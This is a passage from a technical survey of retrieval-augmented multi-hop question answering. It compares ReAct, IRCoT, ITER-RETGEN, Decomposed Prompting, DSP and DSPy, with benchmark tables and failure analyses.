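### Accuracy on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on HotpotQA and FEVER. They compared it with an acting-only version, which removes the thoughts and loosely resembles WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to browse the web. Another baseline was self-consistency, which samples 21 chains of thought and takes the most common answer.

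| Method | HotpotQA (EM) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought, no search | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency, no search | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting, in which the same model answered from memory. It did better on FEVER, where a false claim may differ from a true one by a single detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. ReAct looked up the film, found the year 2007 and rejected the claim, while chain-of-thought prompting accepted the wrong date.

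The best scores came from combining retrieved knowledge with the model's own. One rule starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if ReAct has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if fewer than half of the sampled chains agree, a sign that the model's memory does not support a confident answer. With only 3 to 5 samples, the combinations matched the scores that self-consistency alone reached with 21. All these scores were far below the 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER reached by the best systems trained on those datasets.

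Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 ReAct traces that had led to correct answers. Before fine-tuning, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared at these sizes, because a few examples were not enough to teach a small model both to reason and to search, but after fine-tuning it was the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought helped much less. The team argues that this kind of training makes a model memorize facts, whereas ReAct traces teach it how to find them, which also helps with new questions.

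### How ReAct fails

To see why ReAct trailed chain of thought on HotpotQA, the team sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method and labelled all 200 by hand.

| Type of answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Among incorrect answers** | | |
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
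| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Invented facts or reasoning caused more than half of the sampled chain-of-thought failures and none of the sampled ReAct failures. If the sample is representative, ReAct gave correct, soundly reasoned answers to about 26% of all questions (0.94 × 27.4), compared with 25% for chain of thought (0.86 × 29.4). ReAct's two-point deficit in exact match therefore disappears when correct answers reached by unsound reasoning are excluded.

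A model using ReAct still sometimes made things up. Asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, the model searched for San Marco and found a page about a district of Venice. It found no page for About Time. It then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco came first, which was marked correct.

ReAct's own weakness is reasoning errors, which account for 47% of its failures. In one frequent pattern, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect greedy decoding. They also blame the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less room to lay out its reasoning than a free chain of thought. In another failure, the question listed nine cast members of the musical *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The model began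 searching for the listed actors one by one, though searching for the show would have been more useful.

Useless searches also caused errors, because the model had trouble recovering and rephrasing its query. Chain of thought doesn't search, so when it lacks a fact it guesses, sometimes correctly. ReAct's reliance on what it retrieves can even keep it from using a fact that the model probably knows. For the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, it read two pages, found that neither confirmed or refuted the claim, and answered that there was not enough information. The correct label was "refuted". ReAct thus reasoned less flexibly than chain of thought, but its answers were better grounded. The fallback rules work because the two methods tend to fail on different questions.

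Exact-match scoring understated ReAct's performance. For both methods, nearly three in ten of the sampled failures were correct answers worded differently from the reference answer. Some reference answers were also out of date. For example, one question was about the size of a hotel that had expanded since the dataset was built, and only ReAct, of the methods compared, found the current figure.

### The same loops with a real retriever

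ReAct's weak Wikipedia tools might explain its low scores. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) instead gave ReAct a dense retriever that returned five passages per query. They ran Self-Ask with the same retriever and the same OpenAI model (text-davinci-003), and allowed each method at most five searches. As a baseline, they ran a single search with the user's question, followed by a chain of thought. Because exact match can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, they had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. Bamboogle is a set of 125 two-hop questions from the Self-Ask paper, such as when the first prime minister of the Russian Empire took office. The other columns cover 500 questions each, and the MuSiQue questions are all two-hop.

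| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 50.0 | 44.0 | 28.6 | 60.0 |
| One search, then chain of thought | 65.5 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 61.1 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Self-Ask | 64.8 | 55.9 | 42.9 | 54.8 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct's exact-match score was 24.9, but the judge accepted 61.1% of its answers, 11 points more than when the model answered from memory alone. ReAct did not beat searching only once on any of the four datasets, so poor search tools were not its only problem.

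Self-Ask beat a single search by 5 points on MuSiQue, where each step depends on the one before. On the other datasets it scored about the same or slightly lower. On Bamboogle the model did best with no search at all, probably because it had already learned many of the facts in training and the retrieved passages interfered.

Shao and colleagues point out that in both Self-Ask and ReAct, the model writes each step having read only the passages found so far, so later passages cannot correct an earlier step. Their own method has the model draft a complete answer, searches again with the question and the draft together, and then has the model write a new answer from scratch. Its second round scored 71.2% on HotpotQA. In their experiment, Self-Ask put all retrieved passages before the question, while ReAct left each set after the query that retrieved it. They did not test how much this difference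 mattered.

### Do the thoughts matter?

The largest gains in the ReAct paper were on planning tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it on a counter, the model succeeded in 71% of games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best acting-only prompt. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the thoughts, which the model uses to keep track of what it has done and what comes next.

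Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) dispute this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. ReAct's ALFWorld prompts contain two solved games, always of the same type as the game being played. Verma and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt at a time and recorded the share of games won.

| Model | Original ReAct prompt | All thoughts placed at the start | Thoughts replaced by generic text | Both examples from another type of game |
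|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

Moving the thoughts to the start improved all three GPT models, so the prompt's success with them did not depend on mixing thoughts with actions. Replacing the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase unrelated to the task made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and helped GPT-4. Success rates fell sharply when both examples came from another type of game, even though the games share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there.

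Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the closest example rather than planning. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri et al., 2025), a later journal version, reaches the same conclusion. The evidence is strong that success depends on similar examples, but weaker that the content of the thoughts is irrelevant. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with the original prompt, lost almost half its success rate when generic text replaced the thoughts. GPT-4 and Claude also played only 60 games each.

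The team tested only planning, so how far the critique applies to question answering is a matter of inference. The thoughts may well matter little there too, because in Yao and colleagues' results they added only 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. Whether ReAct also depends on similar examples when answering questions is harder to judge. It used the same randomly chosen examples for every question instead of matching them to the test case. Of the six for HotpotQA, two follow a chain of facts and four compare or choose between two things. Most test questions therefore resembled one of them in form, and ReAct might do worse on a very different kind of question.

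Part of the critique can't fully apply to question answering. In ALFWorld, the model can make a general plan, such as finding the knife, cleaning it and putting it down, before its first action. In the Colorado example, it can plan to look up an area and then its elevation, but it cannot write the query "High Plains" until the second observation supplies the name. The critique is also largely separate from the finding that none of ReAct's sampled failures came from invented facts, which is probably due more to the retrieved text than to the thoughts. Swapping the HotpotQA examples for unrelated ones, as Verma and colleagues did with the games, would show how much of ReAct's question answering is imitation.

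## Using each reasoning sentence as the next query: IRCoT

In ReAct, the model decides when to search, read on or answer. IRCoT (interleaved retrieval guided by chain of thought) removes most of that choice. The model writes an ordinary chain of thought, one sentence at a time, and a program uses each sentence as the next search query. Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, who had also built the MuSiQue dataset, introduced IRCoT in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), two months after Self-Ask and ReAct appeared. Unlike most earlier systems that searched several times per question, IRCoT needs no training.

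### Retrievers trained to search more than once

One HotpotQA question asks which novel by the author of *Armada* will become a Steven Spielberg film. The question does not name the author, Ernest Cline, so searching with its text is likely to miss his page. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) introduced GoldEn Retriever for such cases. It searches for *Armada*, copies "Ernest Cline" from the page it finds, and searches again with that name.

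GoldEn Retriever uses a small reading model to pick each query by selecting a stretch of text from the question and the pages found so far. HotpotQA marks the two articles that each question needs, so a program could generate training examples automatically, using the words that the current text shared with the next needed article as the target query. With ten paragraphs in total, GoldEn Retriever found both articles for 61.0% of development questions, while one search with the question found both for 36.9%. The second query was harder to choose. An ideal first query raised the system's F1 from 49.8 to 52.5, and two ideal queries raised it to 62.3.

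In *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020) encode the question and the passages found so far directly into the vector for the next search, without writing a query. On HotpotQA, recall in the top two passages was 65.9%, compared with 25.2% for a single search in the style of DPR. To test whether written sub-questions would help, they ran a single-hop dense retriever on human-written sub-questions for 100 questions, filling in the correct answer to the first before searching with the second. Recall was 50.0%, compared with 54.9% for their own retriever on the same questions, perhaps because splitting a question leaves each search without useful words from the other part.

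*Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) runs up to four searches. After each one, it adds only the relevant sentences to the query, which keeps the query short. One claim in the tests was that the most valuable player of a game umpired by Red Flaherty entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. To check it, the system has to find Flaherty's World Series games, then Sandy Koufax as the most valuable player of the 1965 series, then Koufax's own page. Khattab and colleagues warn that an error in one search carries over to the next, for example if the system follows the 1958 series, which Flaherty also umpired.

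All three systems learned from thousands of questions with marked evidence passages and made a fixed number of searches. IRCoT replaces the training with worked examples in the prompt, and its number of searches depends on the length of the reasoning.

### The IRCoT loop

IRCoT combines a language model with an ordinary retriever, BM25 in the original experiments.

1. The program searches with the question and collects K paragraphs.
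2. The model reads the question, the collected paragraphs and its own earlier sentences, and writes the next sentence of the chain of thought. If it writes more than one, the program keeps only the first.
3. If the sentence contains the phrase "answer is:", or the model has taken eight steps, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the program searches with that sentence, adds up to K more paragraphs to the collection and returns to step 2. The collection never exceeds 15 paragraphs.
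5. A separate reader receives all the collected paragraphs and answers the question from scratch.

With q for the question, sₜ for the t-th sentence and Pₜ for the paragraphs collected after it, the loop is

P₀ = search(q)

sₜ = first sentence of LM(Pₜ₋₁, q, s₁…sₜ₋₁)

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ ∪ search(sₜ)

Trivedi and colleagues tried K = 2, 4, 6 and 8 and chose the best value for each dataset on 100 development questions. They also wrote chains of thought for 20 questions per dataset and drew sets of 15 from these as worked examples. The examples mix the needed paragraphs with one to three irrelevant ones to show the model how to reason without relying on irrelevant text.

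The IRCoT paper illustrates the method with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia page does not say where it was made.

| Query | Useful result | Sentence the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | The page on Lost Gravity | Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides. |
| Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides. | The page on Mack Rides | Mack Rides is a German company. |
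| Mack Rides is a German company. | Nothing more that the answer requires | So the answer is: Germany. |

The question is also one of the worked examples in the HotpotQA prompts, so it illustrates the loop but is not a test result.

Self-Ask would have searched with a follow-up question, such as "Which country is Mack Rides from?" IRCoT instead searches with the sentence the model has just written. This usually works because the sentence contains the new name, and BM25 gives a lot of weight to rare names. But the query also repeats old words. In the second query, "Lost Gravity" matches the page the program already has.

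The separate reader in step 5 can improve on the answer the loop has already produced. The model writes each sentence before later searches return their paragraphs, and the loop never revises a sentence, whereas the reader gets all the paragraphs at once. With the 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA was 66.5 with a reader and 60.9 when the answer came from the loop's own chain. With GPT-3, the reader raised F1 on MuSiQue from 31.5 to 36.5, but it did not help on every dataset.

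### Recall, answers and false statements

Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single BM25 search on 500 test questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and IIRC. Each IIRC question comes with a passage that lacks part of the information needed to answer it. Both methods could return at most 15 paragraphs. The table shows the results with code-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

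| Dataset | Gain in recall over one search (points) | F1, no retrieval | F1, one search | F1, IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 21.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

F1 rose by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points on the first three datasets. On IIRC, recall rose by 21.2 points but the answers did not improve. GPT-3 did slightly better there without retrieval, so it had probably learned much of the relevant information in training. When a model has already learned the facts, a search therefore helps less than the gain in recall suggests.

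IRCoT also helped smaller models. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 improved by 9.4, 15.3, 5.0 and 2.5 F1 points on the four datasets. With IRCoT, the 3-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 with a single search on all three datasets where the team ran it. Even the smallest Flan-T5, with 0.2 billion parameters, wrote sentences that improved recall, but it couldn't read well enough to use the extra paragraphs to improve its answers.

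The team also tested IRCoT on one dataset using worked examples from another. It still beat a single search in recall and F1 for every pairing of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. ReAct, by contrast, succeeded far less often in the ALFWorld household games when its examples came from a different type of game. The IRCoT test is less demanding, because all three datasets ask multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, but it suggests that the method does not need examples that closely match the question.

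To measure factuality, the team read the chains of thought that GPT-3 wrote for 40 questions from each dataset. A chain counted as faulty if any fact stated before the final answer was false, whether or not the answer was right. Chains written without retrieval had the most errors and IRCoT's had the fewest. IRCoT produced 50% fewer faulty chains than a single search did on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA. The sizes of these reductions are uncertain, because 40 questions is a small sample and the team did the labelling itself.

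One MuSiQue question shows where the errors occur. It asks when the governorship ended in the city where the author of the papal letter *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died.

| Method | Author | City of death | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Pius IX (wrong) | Rome | Wrong |
| One search | John XXIII | Rome (wrong) | 1870 (wrong) |
| IRCoT | John XXIII | Vatican City | 1952 |

Without retrieval, the first sentence of the chain was false and the rest built on it. A single search found the letter's author, who is named on the page that best matches the question, but not the place of death. IRCoT could search again once it had the pope's name.

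### Limits of the tests and the method

IRCoT's scores partly reflect the size of the collections it searched. For HotpotQA, it searched the dataset's own Wikipedia collection of 5.2 million introductory paragraphs. The team built the other three collections from text that came with the datasets or their linked pages. MuSiQue's contained only 139,416 paragraphs and 2WikiMultihopQA's 430,225, while DPR had searched 21 million. A smaller collection has fewer paragraphs that could rank above the right one. The comparison with a single search is fair because both methods searched the same text, but the absolute scores would probably be lower on all of Wikipedia.

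Trivedi and colleagues reported an exact match score of 49.3 for IRCoT on HotpotQA, against a published 35.1 for ReAct, and 57.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 40.1 for Self-Ask. They note that these were not head-to-head comparisons. ReAct used PaLM and looked up Wikipedia pages by title, Self-Ask used Google Search and a different OpenAI model, and each team drew its own sample of test questions. Shao and colleagues tested ReAct and Self-Ask with the same model and retriever but did not include IRCoT. The published scores therefore do not show whether searching with a reasoning sentence is better than letting the model choose its queries.

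The method also takes more computation than a single search. It calls the model once for every sentence, then once more for the reader. The Lost Gravity question takes three searches and four model calls, where a single-search system needs one of each, and every call after the first processes more paragraphs. Many of these searches are unnecessary, like the third one for Lost Gravity. Trivedi and colleagues suggested that future systems could decide when to search, and FLARE (2023) does this by searching only when the model's confidence in its next sentence appears low.

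A false sentence also becomes a bad query. If GPT-3 had written inside the loop that Pius IX was the author of the letter, the program would have searched for Pius IX and added paragraphs about him. IRCoT doesn't check a sentence before searching with it. The model can recover, because the earlier paragraphs stay in the prompt and the reader starts afresh, but the useless new paragraphs take up some of the 15 places. The risk grows with the number of steps, as in any loop that builds on its own output.

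### ITER-RETGEN: searching with a whole draft

The objection that Shao and colleagues raise to Self-Ask and ReAct, that later passages cannot correct an earlier step, also applies to IRCoT's loop. Their own method, ITER-RETGEN (iterative retrieval-generation), searches with a complete draft answer:

yₜ = M(search(yₜ₋₁ + q), q)

Here q is the question, yₜ is the draft from round t, and M is the model. The first round has no draft, so it searches with the question alone, which is the same as ordinary single-shot retrieval followed by a chain of thought. In later rounds, the previous draft is added to the search query but not to the model's input for writing the next draft.

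Shao and colleagues describe a question about the height of the player who won the 2015 Rising Star award in Australian football. The first search finds a page that names the winner, Jesse Hogan, but doesn't give his height. The model then writes from memory that Hogan is 198 cm tall, which is wrong. The second search uses this draft as its query and finds Hogan's page because the draft contains his name, and the model corrects the height to 195 cm. A draft with a false fact can still make a good query, as long as the error is not in the name that the next search depends on.

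The next table gives the share of questions for which the retrieved paragraphs mentioned the answer.

| Dataset | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.5% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.0% | 45.2% | 46.5% |
| MuSiQue (two-hop questions) | 18.6% | 32.3% | 32.9% |
| Bamboogle | 20.8% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

Almost all the improvement came in the second round. Most of these questions need two facts, so a second search is often enough, and the test gives little information about longer chains. Stopping after two rounds takes two model calls and ten paragraphs per question. On HotpotQA, ReAct averaged 2.9 calls and 14.3 paragraphs, and Self-Ask averaged 3.2 calls and 16 paragraphs.

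Two rounds of ITER-RETGEN gave more correct answers than Self-Ask on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle, and slightly fewer on MuSiQue. Much of the advantage on HotpotQA came from questions the model could already answer without searching. ITER-RETGEN got 88.0% of those right and Self-Ask 77.5%. On questions the model could not answer alone, ITER-RETGEN got 54.4% right and Self-Ask 52.0%. Shao and colleagues suggest that Self-Ask's rigid format makes the model too dependent on getting every follow-up question and answer right.

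ITER-RETGEN can also turn wrong text into a wrong query. Its team examined 20 of its failures on HotpotQA after two rounds. Five were correct answers that exact match had rejected, two were reasoning errors made with all the necessary information, and 13 involved retrieval. In ten of those 13, completely wrong reasoning in the first draft had misdirected the second search. IRCoT can go wrong earlier, after a single sentence, but it can also recover sooner, because a good first sentence brings in new evidence before the model writes the next one.

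### IRCoT as a baseline in later research

Researchers still compare new systems with IRCoT, but the versions they run often differ from the original. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) replaces BM25 with the dense retriever Contriever and adds three new passages per search, for at most six searches. *CompactRAG* (2026), a method for reducing model calls, uses five passages per step. *IndexRAG* (Bao and Shi, 2026) limits the loop to three steps of 20 passages each. A low score for "IRCoT" in a recent paper may therefore be due as much to the settings as to the idea.

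Bao and Shi tested every method with GPT-4o-mini and the same dense retriever on 1,000 questions from each dataset. IRCoT did worse than an ordinary single search.

| Method | HotpotQA (F1) | 2WikiMultihopQA (F1) | MuSiQue (F1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.6 | 47.7 | 29.9 | 47.1 |
| IRCoT | 62.5 | 43.1 | 19.3 | 41.6 |
| IndexRAG, one search | 68.9 | 51.7 | 34.4 | 51.7 |
| IRCoT with IndexRAG | 68.7 | 61.2 | 35.0 | 55.0 |

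The largest loss was on MuSiQue, where some questions need four facts, so three steps may have been too few. IndexRAG does part of the reasoning while it builds the index. A language model finds names that occur in several documents and writes facts that connect them. If one document says that Henry Edwards directed the film *Aylwin* and another says that Edwards was born in Weston-super-Mare, the model adds a sentence saying that the director of *Aylwin* was born there, which a single search can then find. Adding these facts to IRCoT's index raised its average by 13.4 points and gave the best average in the study. This combination used 3.2 model calls per question on MuSiQue.

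IRCoT also does poorly in studies of small models. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists exact-match scores for Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, when it searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The averages cover seven datasets, including two single-hop ones not shown here.

| Model and method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
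|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, one search | 34.8 | 25.5 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion, IRCoT | 11.1 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 24.0 | 18.1 |
| 7 billion, one search | 34.9 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| 7 billion, IRCoT | 22.4 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

IRCoT scored higher only on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where one fact depends on another. It scored much lower on Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough and each further sentence can introduce an error. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports identical IRCoT figures for the smaller model, but this is probably not independent confirmation, since Liu and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from earlier papers. Search agents trained by reinforcement learning score far higher, and IG-Search averages 43.0 at the same model size.

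These results seem to contradict the original finding that a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from IRCoT, but the conditions differed. Trivedi and colleagues chose settings and wrote examples for each dataset, searched smaller collections and measured F1, which is more lenient than exact match. IRCoT may need settings and examples tailored to each dataset to work well with a small model.

The retriever matters at least as much as the loop. *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) reports that IRCoT, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, had an exact match score on MuSiQue of 19.1 with ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for every token, and 52.3 with CoopRAG, the paper's own system. On HotpotQA the scores were 45.5 and 64.3. A better query cannot make up for a retriever that ranks the right passage too low, but repeated searching gives a system another chance to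 find it. The system in *SymbolLKG* (2026) searches once and discards weak matches. It did worse than the best IRCoT combination on one measure, recall in the top five passages on 2WikiMultihopQA, because it could not bring back evidence it had discarded.

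## Writing the control flow as a program: decomposed prompting, DSP and DSPy

In IRCoT, a short program runs the searches, but the model's sentences determine what the program looks up and when it stops. A programmer can control more of the process by writing the control flow, the rules that decide which step comes next, in ordinary code. The code might search, prompt the model for a second query, search again and then prompt it for an answer. The model does one small task at a time and does not choose the next one.

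### Decomposed Prompting

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) implements part of this design. It gives a complex question to a decomposer, a language model prompted with examples of how to split such questions. The decomposer writes one sub-question at a time and names the handler that should answer it. A handler can be a language model with its own prompt, another decomposer, or ordinary software such as a search engine. A controller program sends the sub-question to the handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt.

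The question about where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured takes three steps.

1. The decomposer writes "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?" and names the retrieval handler. That handler searches, reads the results and returns "Mack Rides" with the paragraphs it found.
2. The decomposer asks the same handler which country Mack Rides is from. The handler returns "Germany" and more paragraphs.
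3. The decomposer sends the original question and all the paragraphs to a reading handler, which answers "Germany".

Self-Ask generates similar follow-up questions, but it uses a single prompt to teach the model both to split questions and to answer them. With separate handlers, a developer can improve one part without changing the others. Khot and colleagues showed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Systems usually extract the answer from a chain of thought by looking for a number after the words "answer is", which fails when the model words its conclusion differently. Using a second model call to extract the answer raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% with the same reasoning step.

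On 300 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, Decomposed Prompting had a higher F1 than a single search in every case except Codex on HotpotQA, where the two were about equal. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 also benefited, but a GPT-3-sized model had to write the sub-questions because smaller models did not reliably produce the required format.

### Demonstrate-Search-Predict

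The decomposer still chooses each next step. In December 2022, Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrate-Search-Predict*, moved that choice into Python code. Their framework, DSP, connects a frozen language model to a frozen retriever, and the two exchange only text. A simplified two-hop program looks like this:

```
def two_hop(question, training_pairs):
    demos = demonstrate(training_pairs)
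    notes, passages = [], []
    for hop in (1, 2):
        summary, queries = write_queries(demos, notes, passages, question)
        notes.append(summary)
        passages = pick_five(passages, search(queries))
    answers = write_answers(demos, notes, passages, question)
    return most_common(answers)
```

The functions `write_queries` and `write_answers` call the language model, and `search` calls the retriever. The `for` loop fixes the number of searches at two, whatever the model writes.

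The demonstrate stage prepares worked examples for the prompts. A model writes better queries when its prompt contains examples of good ones, but a question-answering dataset usually has only questions and final answers. DSP therefore runs the program on training questions without any worked examples. It saves the queries and passages from a run as a worked example if the answer matches the reference, and otherwise discards them. Khattab and colleagues call this bootstrapping. One of their training questions is when the discoverer of Palomar 4 was born, and the reference answer is 1889. A run that first finds Edwin Hubble and then his birth date provides an example of both queries without anyone writing them by hand.

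A run can still reach the right answer for the wrong reason, as ReAct did with the board game San Marco. The team's program for single-hop questions also discards runs whose passages lack the answer, but that check would miss a case like this. The page ReAct found is about a district of Venice, and it contains the words "San Marco".

In the search stage, the model summarizes what it has read and writes a query for what is missing. For the question about the Halden bridge's designer, the model would name Ida Moll in its second summary and ask where Moll was born in its second query. The program for HotpotQA samples ten queries per search and adds up each passage's probability across the ten result lists. A passage with a probability of 0.3 in two lists gets 0.6 and ranks above one with 0.5 in a single list. The final prompt contains the summaries, two passages from the first search and three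 from the second.

The predict stage uses self-consistency, which was also a baseline for ReAct. It samples 20 chains of thought and takes a vote among their answers. The team also designed a version that repeats the whole program, including the searches, and takes a vote over the results. This can correct a bad search, whereas the 20 chains all depend on the same passages.

The next table compares DSP programs with three other ways of using the same GPT-3.5 model (text-davinci-002). All the systems that searched used ColBERTv2. SQuAD is used here without its passages, so the systems had to find them, and QReCC contains questions asked during a conversation.

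| System | SQuAD (EM) | HotpotQA (EM) | QReCC (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| One search, then answer | 33.8 | 36.9 | 31.6 |
| Self-Ask | 9.3 | 25.2 | – |
| Self-Ask, improved prompt | 9.0 | 28.6 | – |
| DSP program | 36.6 | 51.4 | 35.0 |

DSP gained 14.5 points over a single search on HotpotQA but only 2.8 on SQuAD, where one passage is usually enough and the DSP program also searched once. On HotpotQA, DSP differed from the single-search baseline in several ways, including the second search, the ten queries, the bootstrapped examples and the vote, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The team also used these three datasets while developing the framework, which probably favours DSP.

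Self-Ask did worse than the model alone on SQuAD, apparently because it split questions that needed no splitting. To work out when *The Kidnapping of Edgardo Mortara* takes place, it asked what the work was and when it was published, and answered 1997 instead of 1858. Some of its follow-up questions were also poor search queries, such as "what is the name of the national park?", which does not identify any park. Shao and colleagues later found that Self-Ask did about as well as a single search on HotpotQA, using a newer OpenAI model and more lenient scoring, so the size of its deficit here depends partly on the set-up.

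### DSPy

DSP's successor, DSPy, also automates most of the prompt writing (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023). The programmer declares what each model call takes in and gives back. For the step that writes a search query, the declaration "context, question -> search_query" is enough. DSPy turns it into a prompt and extracts the query from the model's output. The programmer connects the steps with ordinary code, including loops and conditions.

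An optimizer fills in the rest of the prompt, using the program, some training questions and a metric such as exact match (EM). The optimizer the team used most bootstraps worked examples as DSP does, tries different sets of them and keeps the set with the best score. This took minutes to tens of minutes in the team's experiments. The table gives EM on 300 HotpotQA development questions for GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

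| Program | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Random question-answer pairs | 34.3 | 27.5 |
| One search | Random question-answer pairs | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| One search | Bootstrapped | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| Two searches | Random question-answer pairs | 36.9 | 34.7 |
| Two searches | Bootstrapped | 48.7 | 42.0 |
| Two searches, vote among several tuned copies | Bootstrapped | 54.7 | 50.0 |

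Before tuning, the second search added almost nothing. Bootstrapping added 11.8 points to the two-search program with GPT-3.5, and the share of questions for which the program retrieved both needed passages rose from 38.3% to 47.0%. The tuned prompts therefore produced better queries as well as better-worded answers. Scores were lower on the test questions, where the same tuned program scored 39.6.

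The team also fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on successful runs of the Llama program. The T5 model scored 39.3 on the development questions, slightly above GPT-3.5 with the untuned two-search program. Its training needed only 200 questions with answers and 800 without.

### Tuning prompts against a score

Later optimizers also rewrite the instructions. They look for the prompt texts S that maximize a program's average score:

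average score of S = (1/|D|) × Σ over (x, a) in D of μ(Φ_S(x), a)

Here Φ_S is the program with prompts S, D is a set of questions x with reference answers a, and μ is the metric. The score covers only the final answer, so it does not show which step caused a failure. Steps are also hard to tune one by one because a new prompt for one step can change the text that later steps receive, as *ADOPT* (2025) points out.

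Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, which works in three stages.

1. It bootstraps several sets of worked examples for each step.
2. A language model writes candidate instructions for each step, after reading summaries of the data and the program.
3. A statistical model learns from small test batches which combinations score well and picks the next ones to try.

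The third stage is necessary because the combinations multiply. Ten instructions and ten example sets for each of two steps give 10,000 combinations.

With Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, the two-search HotpotQA program scored 36.1 EM on the test set before tuning. Tuning the instructions alone raised this to at most 39.3, tuning the examples to 46.2, and tuning both to 46.4. Instructions mattered more when the task had hidden rules. In a version of HotpotQA that required different answer formats for people, dates and places, the score was 6.0 before tuning, 10.4 with tuned examples, 14.6 with tuned instructions and 23.3 with both. The optimizer could not infer these rules from the data alone, so a person had to state them in the starting prompt.

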